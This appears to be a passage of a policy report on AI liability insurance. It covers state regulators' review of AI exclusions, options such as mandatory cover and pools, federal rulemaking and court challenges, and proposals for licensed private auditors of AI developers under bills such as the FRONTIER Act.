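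The narrow requirement is stronger in theory but has weaker evidence to support it. No country has tried it on AI, and in nuclear power, where a similar requirement applied, insurers worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that compulsory cover would create a party that loses money when a safety assessment is wrong. An insurer with $2 billion at stake would certainly have a reason to assess developers carefully, but it might not be able to tell a safe frontier model from a dangerous one, and a statute can't supply that knowledge.

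### Measuring whether the requirement works

If an AI law staggered the start dates of its insurance requirement, as the Texas drilling rule did, researchers could separate the effect of insurance from the effect of better models released the same year. The law could assign the dates by lottery. Lloyd's also phased in its order to clarify cyber cover, starting in January 2020, but it did so by type of insurance. Losses differ between types anyway, so comparing them would not isolate the order's effect.

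Suppose 1,000 companies run customer-service agents and each averages two reportable incidents a year. Half must insure from January 2028 and the other half a year later. If insurance had no effect, each group would report about 1,000 incidents in 2028. If the insured group reported 900, the gap would be a little larger than chance usually produces, provided the incidents were unrelated. Detecting an effect much smaller than 10 percent would require more companies or a longer delay between the two dates. This comparison could not work for five frontier developers and a disaster expected once in 1,000 years.

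Both groups would have to report incidents from before the first start date, whether or not anyone made a claim. Companies that stopped using agents would have to report that too, because the Texas rule worked partly by driving small drillers out of the market. Data on premiums, refusals of coverage and the safeguards insurers demanded would help researchers tell whether companies had become more careful or had just stopped using agents. Illinois already requires frontier developers, but not ordinary deployers, to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

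Insurance may also change what companies report. A company that fears a higher premium has a reason not to report errors, while one whose insurer requires detailed logs will discover more of them. Researchers could check the reports against lawsuits and customer complaints, or have the same auditors examine a random sample of companies from both groups.

When disasters are too rare to produce useful statistics, the government can still ask insurers what losses they expect. Under the federal terrorism insurance programme, the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack each year and asks insurers to estimate their losses, according to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. A similar exercise for AI could describe a faulty update to a popular model. The estimates would show whether one event could bankrupt several insurers, but not whether insurance had made the event less likely.

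Someone also has to use the results. The University of Connecticut must evaluate the state's pilot scheme for private AI verifiers, due to start in July 2027, and recommend whether to make it permanent. An insurance law could require the same kind of evaluation and recommendation, and expire after five years unless the legislature renewed it.

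## Using insurance regulators' powers over AI cover

An insurance requirement needs a new statute, but state insurance officials already have powers over the policies companies buy. They can reject a policy's wording, question its price and demand data from the insurer. They have so far used these powers on AI mainly to approve exclusions.

### Why states regulate insurers

In 1869 the US Supreme Court ruled that insurance wasn't interstate commerce, which left the states to regulate it. The Court reversed that ruling in 1944. To protect the states' powers, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body, proposed the bill that became the McCarran-Ferguson Act (NAIC, *McCarran-Ferguson Act*, 2024).

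Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal statute overrides a state insurance law only if the statute "specifically relates to the business of insurance" (United States Code, *Regulation of Insurance*, 2023). So if Congress barred the states from regulating AI but didn't mention insurance, a state could probably still restrict AI exclusions in insurance policies.

The Act also exempts insurers from part of federal antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing on prices or terms. *Legal Principles Defining the Scope of the Federal Antitrust Exemption for Insurance* (2005), an opinion by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists three conditions: the activity must belong to the business of insurance, state law must regulate it, and it must not involve a boycott, coercion or intimidation. Courts have applied the exemption to insurers that set rates together, agreed not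 to offer certain kinds of cover or jointly revised policy wording. GAO doubts that all the older rulings would survive today.

In a 1978 Supreme Court case, malpractice insurance customers alleged that three insurers had refused to sell them any policy, to force them to accept a fourth insurer's new terms. The Court treated this as a boycott and let them sue. Under a later ruling, agreeing on terms is not a boycott, but refusing unrelated business to force someone to accept them is. Reinsurers could therefore probably agree to exclude AI losses, but they would risk a lawsuit if they jointly refused to reinsure an insurer's fire policies until it excluded AI losses too or made its customers pass a safety test.

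Insurers' antitrust exemption may matter more for AI than for older risks. Insurance Journal's *Report to Congress* (2005) describes a GAO study that found that, without the exemption, insurers might still be able to pool past claims but could no longer project future losses together. Past claims predict next year's house fires reasonably well, but if insurers know that chatbots produced 8 claims per million conversations in 2026, they still have to estimate how newer models will change that rate. A small insurer can't do this well alone. When Congress removed the exemption for health insurers in 2021, it kept protection for collecting past loss data and writing voluntary standard forms. AI liability cover still has the wider exemption.

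A data pool that included AI developers would have a weaker claim to insurers' exemption from antitrust law. Courts ask whether an activity involves only insurance companies, and they have refused the exemption for insurers' agreements with car repair shops and medical providers. An agreement among several insurers and developers to share usage records could still be legal, but it would probably have to comply with ordinary antitrust law.

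### How a state reviews an AI exclusion

Verisk files the standard generative AI exclusion for general liability policies with a state's insurance department, and an insurer that wants to use the exclusion then files to adopt it. The Texas Department of Insurance keeps a public list of such reference filings, with the date it accepted each one. An insurer can also file its own wording, as W. R. Berkley did.

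An official at the state insurance department checks the wording of the insurer's form against state law. The tests vary, but officials can usually reject a form that is misleading, ambiguous or contrary to public policy. In some states the insurer must wait for approval. In others, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, it can treat the form as approved if the department doesn't reject it within a set time. If the official objects, the insurer can answer or change the wording. According to the actuarial firm Milliman, an official who finds too many problems may refuse the filing, and the insurer then has to start again and pay new fees.

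Under a separate test, prices must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The last means that customers with the same expected costs should pay the same. An official will struggle to apply this test to AI. In the earlier example, the loan company's premium was $400,000, but modest errors in the underwriter's estimates could have made the right figure $3.2 million. An official could also ask why a policy's price hasn't fallen now that it excludes AI. The insurer might reply that it never charged for AI. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as saying that general liability insurers don't currently price AI risks.

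None of these tests is directly about whether an exclusion will make deployers more careful. An official might use the public policy test to refuse an exclusion and protect victims, but the refusal doesn't oblige the insurer to keep selling the policy.

Not every insurer will use an exclusion once a state approves it. AIG has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed. Competition may deter others, since customers can move to an insurer that still covers AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Claims Journal (republished by Carrier Management) that aggressive exclusions could make policies less attractive. She still expects insurers to adopt some version quickly. The head of the broker Marsh has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty,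 Marsh CEO Says*).

### How many exclusions regulators have approved

The claim that states approved more than 80 percent of requests comes from a single news article, The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage* (23 April 2026). CSIS and others repeat it. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, but insurers may simply have filed more there.

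Insuraviews, a company that analyses filings, reached a different figure for almost the same period. It found that regulators had approved just over 41 percent of AI exclusions and refused fewer than 1 percent. The most likely explanation for the gap is that many filings were still awaiting a decision. If regulators had decided 42 of every 100 filings and approved 41, their approval rate for decided filings was about 98 percent. By the end of July, 58 percent of the filings that Trades Coverage counted were in force. Rosanes reports that every state except Minnesota had at least one, but this doesn't show that Minnesota refused any.

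A low refusal rate can understate regulators' resistance, because a filing still counts as approved if the insurer narrowed its wording after an objection. Insurance Journal's *Regulator Objections Quantified* (2026) reports that the software company ZestyAI found that 44 percent of approved rate filings had drawn at least one objection. That study covered prices, not exclusions, but it suggests that regulators often object to a filing before approving it.

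Without naming the insurers, Insuraviews gave four reasons for the refusals it found: overly broad wording, poor or missing definitions of generative AI, conflicts with new state AI laws, and clauses that removed the insurer's duty to defend. That duty normally requires a liability insurer to pay for lawyers as soon as someone sues over something the policy might cover. Berkley's exclusion applies to any "actual or alleged" use of AI, so, as CSIS points out, a plaintiff could remove a company's cover just by mentioning AI in the lawsuit.

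About 40 percent of the AI exclusions that insurers filed were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once an ordinary policy reaches its limit. A company could therefore keep its first $1 million of cover for an AI accident and lose the next $10 million, leaving the people with the worst injuries most likely to go unpaid.

### AI cover that escapes review

All these figures leave out insurers that don't have to file their policy wording. The table compares the main ways to buy liability cover, though details vary between states.

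| Type of insurer | Who owns it | Who reviews its wording | Does a state fund pay claims if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | Investors or policyholders | Usually every state where it sells | Usually, up to a cap |
| Surplus lines | Investors or policyholders | Usually nobody | Rarely |
| Captive | The firm it covers | At most, the place that licenses it | No |
| Risk retention group | Members in similar businesses | Mainly the state that licenses it | No |

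A broker can usually place cover with a surplus lines insurer only after admitted insurers have declined the risk, although large buyers are often exempt from that rule. New AI cover tends to start in the surplus lines market because nobody has the claims data to justify a price to a regulator. Surplus lines insurers can also change a contract quickly because they don't have to file the change. An admitted insurer that revised its definition of an AI agent every quarter, in 50 states and the District of Columbia, could have to make 204 filings a year. Lloyd's insurers, who back Armilla's policy, sell in the United States mostly as surplus lines insurers.

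OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use them for some of their risks. CSIS describes a captive as a partition within the owner's balance sheet, because the owner still bears the losses unless the captive buys reinsurance. A developer's captive therefore adds no cover for the companies that deploy its models.

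A risk retention group spreads losses among its members. Congress created the modern version in 1986, when many businesses couldn't find liability cover, and let a group licensed in one state operate in all of them. The mutual that Trout wants frontier developers to form could be a risk retention group. States other than the one that licensed it would have little control over the wording of its policies, but under the 1986 law, a state that requires proof of insurance for a licence can decide whether to accept those policies as proof.

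This freedom lets insurers try out definitions and conditions while the technology changes, but injured people have weaker protection if the insurer fails. If an admitted insurer goes bankrupt owing $250,000 to someone injured by a deployer's AI system, a state guaranty fund will usually pay, whereas the victim of a surplus lines insurer's failure usually has to rely on the deployer's own assets. A large loan company can check an insurer's finances before buying cover, but its borrowers have no say in which insurer it uses.

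Forcing new AI cover into the admitted market now would probably be a mistake. Form review has not stopped insurers from excluding AI, so buyers would gain less from that review than they might expect, and insurers would lose room to experiment. A state could deal with the risk of an insurer going bankrupt separately, as New Jersey does with a guaranty fund for some surplus lines policies.

### Clear notice and an end to silent cover

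The simplest reform is to make insurers tell customers when they remove AI cover. States already regulate renewal notices. New York, for example, makes insurers warn most business customers 60 to 120 days before renewing a policy with a new exclusion. A contractor who knows about an AI exclusion can look for other cover or check the AI's work more carefully.

Insurers might respond by reducing AI cover in other ways. Fenwick notes that they can change definitions, base forms or even application questions. The notice rule should therefore apply to any change that reduces cover for AI. Policyholders may also not read longer warnings, and no warning helps a victim whose claim the policy excludes.

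CSIS would go further and set a deadline for insurers to state, for each type of policy, whether they cover AI, exclude it or leave the question open. The NAIC can recommend this but can't order it, so each state would have to require it through its own form review or by law. CSIS wants the NAIC to bring state and federal officials together soon, because Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was considering new exclusions for AI agents.

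British insurers don't need approval for their policy wording, so regulators had to deal with silent cyber cover another way. In 2017 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises insurers' finances, told insurers to measure and manage the risk. In early 2019 the PRA asked them for plans to reduce it, and Lloyd's issued its own order that July. The same two bodies would set the deadline that Trout and colleagues want for AI. A Lloyd's order would also apply to many American surplus lines policies, which state officials don't review.

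CSIS accepts that such an order would lead to more exclusions at first. But it expects companies that discover a gap in their policies to ask for AI cover, and insurers to start selling it, as they did with cyber insurance. For contractors who can't find a separate AI policy, the deadline would only confirm that they have no cover.

### Making insurers offer AI cover

A state could require every insurer that sells general liability policies to offer AI cover for an extra premium. This would normally need a statute. The federal terrorism insurance law is one precedent, but it backs insurers with public money. California's requirement that home insurers offer earthquake cover is a better guide to what happens without public money.

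Since 1985, California has required home insurers to offer earthquake cover too. After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, insurers with more than 90 percent of the market restricted or stopped sales of new home policies, because this was the only way to avoid selling earthquake cover. The state had to create a separate earthquake insurer in 1996. A duty to offer AI cover could similarly lead insurers to refuse ordinary liability policies to companies that use AI. They would have less reason to do so if the duty applied only to the first $1 million of cover and they could turn away customers who fail a safety test.

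Insurers could also comply by offering cover at a price nobody would pay. The rule against excessive rates should prevent this, but an official without claims data can't easily tell a fair price from one set to deter buyers.

Another option is a shared pool for companies that can't get cover. States created such pools for doctors in the 1970s, when malpractice insurers withdrew, and most have something similar for drivers. State law usually requires the state's insurers to join the pool and share its losses.

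Pools tend to charge too little, because their customers can vote and complain. In an invented example, 200 deployers join an AI pool, and each pays $12,000 a year but has expected annual claims of $20,000. The pool loses $1.6 million a year, which insurers recover from their other customers. Careful businesses would then subsidize the deployers that insurers least wanted to cover, and the low premiums would give those deployers too little reason to improve. A pool would do less harm if it charged more than the ordinary market and accepted only companies that had passed basic tests. Some deployers can't get cover because nobody understands their systems, and a pool could give them time to build a record. A deployer that keeps failing tests should probably remain uninsured.

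### Approving discounts for tested safeguards

Officials can use their power over rates to approve discounts for safer AI systems, as Alabama does for storm-resistant roofs. The rule against unfair discrimination makes this difficult, because an insurer has to show that customers who get the discount will cost less to insure, but it can't collect that evidence until some customers use the safer systems. An official could approve a discount for two years and require the insurer to report claims separately for customers with and without those systems.

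CSIS suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner, who oversees the country's largest insurance market, encourage insurers to charge less for AI systems that pass an independent check. The non-profit Fathom, which developed the idea of licensing private bodies to carry out such checks, sponsored the CSIS paper. If the discount exceeded what insurers saved on claims, customers whose systems hadn't passed the check would pay the difference. Deployers might also keep using a certified safeguard after a better one became available.

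State laws against rebates could prevent insurers from offering free safety tests to AI deployers. Regulators introduced these laws to stop insurers from winning customers with gifts, and a free test could look like one. In 2020 the NAIC revised its model law to let insurers give away services that reduce risk. A state that has adopted the change can let an insurer test a small deployer's chatbot for free, which may do more good than a discount of a few hundred dollars.

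### Collecting data and testing for disaster

State officials can already require the insurers they license to file financial reports, using standard forms designed by the NAIC. The NAIC added a separate report on cyber insurance for 2015, which is a precedent for the AI report that Trout and colleagues propose. They also ask Lloyd's to collect the same figures, which would cover much of the surplus lines market.

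A report limited to policies that name AI would miss silent cover, where most of the risk still lies because ordinary policies can cover AI losses without mentioning AI. Insurers would also have to mark AI-related claims under those policies, and they would disagree about which ones count. If a landlord's AI agent misfiles a warning about gas, one insurer might record the explosion as an AI loss and another as a gas leak. Total premiums and claims would show whether the market was growing and profitable, but officials would need a sample of detailed claims, with names removed, to learn which safeguards worked.

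Regulators already have a duty to check that insurers can pay claims, and they could also use it to ask insurers what an AI disaster would cost them. The PRA included cyber attacks and a cloud outage in its 2022 tests of British insurers. Trout and colleagues recommend testing AI scenarios in both countries. They also suggest that insurers may be too relaxed about AI risk. In one survey, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while in another only one in five businesses said they had mature controls for autonomous agents. The surveys asked different groups different questions, so this is only weak evidence.

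A scenario might assume that a popular model gives wrong answers for a week before anyone notices. An insurer with 10,000 business customers would have to find out how many use that model and what they use it for, which most insurers don't ask. Some insurers would then exclude AI from more policies. Others might limit how many customers using the same model they cover, or buy reinsurance.

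## Giving auditors and insurers public duties that courts will uphold

State insurance officials supervise insurers, but that gives them no general power to make AI deployers buy insurance or open their systems to inspection. A federal rule could require both nationwide, but it would have to survive a court challenge.

Suppose Congress passes a law telling the Commerce Department to make AI deployers "demonstrate financial responsibility" for the harm their systems may cause. The department then writes a rule for companies whose AI agents can change customers' accounts or control equipment. Each company must carry $5 million of liability insurance and pass a yearly audit by a private firm, based on a standard that a private body wrote. The loan company from the earlier examples fails its audit, has to switch off its agent, and sues.

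### What the statute allows

The loan company would probably start by arguing that Congress never mentioned audits. A court would once have accepted the department's reading of an unclear statute if that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's view.

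The dispute in *Loper Bright* was about paying for private inspectors. A federal agency had ordered herring boats to hire government-certified observers, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The statute let the agency put observers on boats but didn't clearly say that herring boats had to pay for them. The Supreme Court left the lower courts to decide whether the agency could make them pay.

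"Financial responsibility" plainly covers insurance but is hard to read as covering an audit. The department could argue that nobody can insure an agent safely without testing it. The loan company would answer that the insurer can decide for itself whether testing is needed. Congress could avoid the argument by stating in the law that the department may require audits and that deployers must pay for them.

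Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still leave some details to an agency's discretion, for instance by telling it to set an "appropriate" amount of cover. A court then checks that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. The statute should also mention liability insurance by name, because under the McCarran-Ferguson Act state insurance law may override a general federal law.

### Notice, comments and reasons

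After inviting comments on a draft rule, the department must answer the important ones. The final rule can differ from the draft only in ways the public could have foreseen. If the draft required only insurance and the final rule added an audit, a court would probably strike down the audit requirement.

An agency might have little time to write its rules. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give that official 180 days to write rules for licensing private verifiers. Two other sets of rules, on developers' safety plans and on which model changes count as substantial, would be due the same day. Federal agencies often need more than a year for one major rule.

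An agency that rushes a rule may leave a good objection unanswered. In 2024 the Supreme Court blocked an air pollution rule because the Environmental Protection Agency probably hadn't explained why the rule would still make sense if some states dropped out. Someone commenting on the insurance rule might similarly ask what happens if only two insurers sell the coverage.

The department must also explain its choices. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. It repealed the order in 1981 because carmakers planned to put detachable automatic belts in almost every car, and drivers might detach them. State Farm, a car insurer, challenged the repeal, and the Supreme Court ruled it arbitrary, partly because the Department of Transportation had never considered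 requiring airbags alone.

The Commerce Department would therefore have to explain why it chose $5 million over $1 million or $50 million. If it copied the figure from California's rule for driverless cars, a court might ask why the same amount suits a loan company's chatbot. The department would also have to explain why it picked one private standard over competing ones. However, in a 2021 case about media ownership, the Supreme Court held that an agency may act on imperfect evidence and needn't commission its own studies. The department could acknowledge that its loss estimates are rough and promise to review the amount in two years.

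*State Farm* would also require a later administration to give reasons for repealing the rule, and an insurer that had built a business around the audits could challenge a careless repeal.

Insurers would still face the risk of late challenges. Under another 2024 ruling, the usual six-year limit for suing a federal agency over a rule starts when the rule first harms the company that sues. A start-up founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a rule from 2028. Congress can set a shorter deadline in the statute.

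### When private bodies hold government power

The loan company's last argument would be that private organisations now decide whether it may run its agent. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with miners' representatives, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected to letting some companies bind their competitors. Congress then rewrote the coal law so that private boards could only propose prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that version in 1940.

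The Amtrak case, *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), concerned a law that let Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, write punctuality standards for passenger trains jointly with a federal agency. Freight railroads sued because they share their tracks with Amtrak's trains. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose, although the statute called it a private company. In 2016 a lower court ruled that the scheme was still unfair because it gave a self-interested company power over its competitors. In 2018 that court removed a clause that let an arbitrator overrule the federal agency, and it allowed the standards to stand.

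A mutual insurer owned by frontier developers could face the same objection if the law let it write standards for a rival that wasn't a member. The government should therefore make the final decision on any standard that binds nonmembers.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) clarified how closely officials must check a private body's work. Telecoms companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. The Federal Communications Commission sets their rate using forecasts from a private non-profit company, and the figures take effect if the commission doesn't act within 14 days. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the company only advises the commission, which makes the decisions. The Commerce Department could probably rely on a private AI standard in the same way, provided it approved the standard and could change it.

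Private enforcement is more open to legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Congress had given a private horse-racing body too much power to investigate and punish people without federal supervision. Other appeals courts had upheld the same law, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sent the dispute back to be reconsidered in light of *Consumers' Research*. To be safe, the AI statute shouldn't let a failed audit automatically shut down an agent. The auditor could report the failure, the loan company could reply, and the department could then decide whether to suspend the agent. The company could challenge that decision in court.

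An insurer's refusal to sell cover is harder to challenge because courts usually treat it as a private business decision. In 1999 the US Supreme Court held that workers' compensation insurers were not acting for the state when they withheld payment for medical treatment pending a review, even though state law allowed them to do so. The loan company can try another insurer if several sell AI cover, but if only one does, its refusal has much the same effect as the loss of a licence.

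A statute could let a company appeal to the department after three insurers have refused to cover it. The department probably shouldn't force an insurer to take the risk. It could accept a bond instead of insurance, or let the agent keep running provided an employee makes every account change.

### How a private standard becomes law

A federal agency can make a private standard binding by citing it in a rule, without reprinting the text. The citation covers only the edition the agency adopted, so when a new edition comes out, the old one remains the law until the agency changes its rule. Some federal workplace safety rules still cite standards from the 1960s.

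This would be a serious problem for an AI standard that changes every quarter, as AIUC-1 does. If the rule instead required companies to follow "the latest edition", the private body could change the law by itself, which is risky under *Carter Coal*.

American toy safety law offers a compromise. When the standards body ASTM revises its toy standard, the new edition normally becomes binding 180 days after ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The commission can block it within the first 90 days if it finds that the revision doesn't improve safety. If an AI standard were revised quarterly under the same deadlines, the binding edition would always be two editions behind the latest, and officials would have to start reviewing each revision as soon as they finished the last. A yearly edition, with faster updates only for serious new dangers, would be more realistic.

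Trout and colleagues suggest that governments recognise effective private standards in official guidance or in their purchasing rules, and that industry bodies accredit the auditors. This would avoid most of the legal problems. If a government agency buys only certified AI agents, companies that don't sell to it have nothing to challenge. But the rule wouldn't apply to the loan company either.

Private bodies often sell their standards, so when a regulation cites one, companies and citizens may have to pay to read the law. Federal rules require an agency to ensure that a cited standard is "reasonably available" to the people it affects, which doesn't always mean free. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a non-profit could post such standards online without infringing copyright. Free posting helps readers, but a standards body that loses sales may have less money for revisions.

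Developers could train a model on the audit's test questions if the questions were public. The department could publish the standard and the pass mark but keep the questions secret, as examiners do. A company that failed would then need a way to check the result, such as a second test with new questions or a review by an official who can see the original questions.

### The schemes on offer

No legislature has adopted anything like the imaginary rule, but several have considered private audits like the ones it uses. Most of these proposals rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to check whether AI developers or systems meet a standard.

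| Scheme | Who would check | Effect on lawsuits | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Private bodies accredited by the state attorney general | Shield for certified developers | Failed |
| Virginia's study | A state commission studies IVOs | None | Enacted |
| Connecticut's pilot | Up to five state-approved IVOs | Certificate helps in court but is not a full shield | Enacted, not yet started |
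| FRONTIER Act, July text | IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department | Shield for the IVO | Not passed, since revised |
| White House Accord | Outside auditors hired by the companies | None | Voluntary |

SB 813 would have given developers protection from lawsuits if they met an accredited body's standards. Weil and Arnold's warning about other liability shields applies here. Suppose a $5 million precaution would prevent $50 million of harm a year on average, but the standard doesn't require it. A certified developer that no longer had to pay for the harm would have no financial reason to take the precaution. It would also need less insurance, so its insurer would have less reason to ask for it. Connecticut's certificate is less damaging because a victim can still win a lawsuit.

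Virginia has so far ordered only a study, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act would require the largest frontier developers to hire an IVO. It would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate, judged by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and only the Secretary could halt the model.

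These provisions would probably survive a challenge based on *Carter Coal*. The government would approve each IVO's methods, could order a fresh assessment, and would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The IVO would recommend corrections, and the developer would have to reply within 14 days. The July text doesn't require the developer to carry out the recommendations, though it permits rules on mandatory corrections. Without that requirement, the bill is easier to defend in court but weaker as a safety measure.

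The bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. If an IVO carelessly approved a model that then caused $20 billion in property damage, the IVO would owe nothing. The developer would still be liable, but its insurer probably couldn't recover any of its losses from the IVO, even though it had relied on the IVO's report.

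LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the July bill waiting in a House committee. Trahan had revised it by December. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the new version as having no binding federal safety standards. They report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs but would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies.

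The White House Accord, which six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, has no statutory basis. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord calls for internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that federal legislation may follow.

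Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the standards for their internal controls aren't due until January. The companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. A company that skipped its audit would break no regulation, although it might face a deception claim if it said publicly that it had been audited. An insurer could strengthen the promise by refusing to renew a developer's cover without seeing the audit report.

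### Who chooses the referee

Supporters of private verification think official testing rules would soon be out of date. Fathom, the non-profit that promotes IVOs, praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard and letting competing verifiers improve their methods, under threat of losing their licences for poor work. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, also prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards set in law. In June the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

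Weil answers in AI Frontiers that verifiers will compete to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks shopped among credit-rating agencies for good ratings on risky securities. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but Weil points out that it would need experts to spot the leniency, and private verifiers were proposed because it lacks those experts.

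The July text of the FRONTIER Act deals with part of this. An IVO would have to disclose its funding and show that it was independent of the AI industry. For a separate yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety plans, the bill forbids payment that depends on the result. Neither provision stops an IVO from worrying that a developer won't renew its contract. The bill would also take away an IVO's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could keep its licence for many years.

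The government could choose the auditors instead of letting companies hire their own. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Half the factories in the experiment were assigned an auditor at random, who was paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories cut their pollution.

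This is good evidence that choosing and paying auditors differently can make them more honest, even without insurance. It also suggests that Weil may overstate how much expertise the government needs, because officials who recheck a sample of reports don't have to assess every model themselves. But nobody can check whether an AI model was close to causing a catastrophe as directly as an inspector can remeasure a chimney's smoke the next day.

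Weil would make insurers the verifiers, because they lose money when they approve a dangerous developer. Suppose a verifier finds a flaw that adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster, so the flaw costs society $200 million a year on average. The table compares two verifiers that could ignore it. (These figures are invented.)

| | IVO with legal immunity | Insurer with a $500 million limit |
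|---|---|---|
| Yearly income at risk if it reports the flaw and loses the customer | $3 million fee | $4 million profit |
| Average yearly loss if it ignores the flaw | None, apart from its reputation | $5 million |

The insurer does only slightly better by acting. It also bears just 2.5 percent of the cost to society, so it wouldn't spend much on looking for such flaws. And it could instead raise the premium by $5 million and leave the flaw alone, which a frontier developer might prefer if fixing it would delay a release.

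Developers would also choose their insurers, as they would choose an IVO, so insurers could compete by checking less. Weil replies that an insurer that checks too little will pay for it in claims. That is true when claims are frequent. Cyber insurers competed by asking for little more than a questionnaire until ransomware claims surged, and insurers covering a disaster expected once in a hundred years would take far longer to tighten their checks.

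Weil accepts that insurers have too little at stake to price the most extreme risks, and would keep public oversight of those. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and answer for false ones, which conflicts with the immunity in the July bill. Weil suggests that Congress could connect verification to insurance by amending the bill, but the amendment would have to remove the immunity for insurers. Otherwise, if a developer's insurer became its licensed IVO, the immunity clause might, read literally, bar a claim on the policy after a catastrophe.

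An insurer's financial stake is useful alongside an independent audit but is a poor replacement for one. A statute could have the department assign the auditor and send the report to both officials and the insurer. The insurer would then have money at risk and information from a source the developer hadn't picked.

### Which state insurance duties federal law could override

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can also bar the states from regulating a subject at all. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to recommend a federal AI law that would override conflicting state laws. A draft by Representatives Trahan and Jay Obernolte followed in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state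 laws* (2026) describes its main restriction on the states.

The sponsors narrowed the restriction when they turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had opposed the June version and endorsed the new one, according to Capitol Releases. Another group, ARI, still criticized the provision in its article *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. On catastrophic risk, the July text would stop states from placing new disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as the restriction's targets.

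Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws, but a later bill could bring back the July clause. The table shows how that clause would probably affect some possible state insurance laws.

| State law | Would it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers of AI agents must carry $1 million of cover | Yes | The clause lets states regulate deployers |
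| Insurers may not exclude AI losses from required policies | Yes | The duty falls on insurers |
| Frontier developers must carry $2 billion of cover | Probably | Insurance isn't one of the three areas |
| Frontier developers must pass an outside safety audit to get that cover | Probably not | The clause covers outside audits |
| Frontier developers must report catastrophic incidents to a state database for insurers | No | The clause covers incident reporting |

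A state could still get some of the benefit of an audit by requiring only insurance. Insurers would then decide what to inspect and demand the audit under a private contract. The July text might bar this too, because it prohibits states from making developers obtain "other approval" before releasing a model if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk, and a developer could argue that a compulsory policy is a form of approval. Illinois also couldn't safely attach an insurance certificate to its existing filing for frontier developers if that filing was no longer enforceable.

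The line between developers and deployers could also cause trouble, because the July text counts any company that trains or owns an AI model as a developer, even if it uses the model only internally. A state could require a bank to insure its AI agent, but if the bank had trained the model itself, the state might not be able to require it to test the model first.

Federal law can also block the lawsuits that liability insurance pays for. After the *State Farm* ruling, the Department of Transportation wrote a new rule that phased in safety devices and let carmakers choose among several of them. Someone injured in a 1987 Honda without an airbag sued the company under ordinary state liability law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked the claim because it would have penalised a choice that the federal rule deliberately allowed. The Court did so even though the federal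 statute expressly preserved state liability claims.

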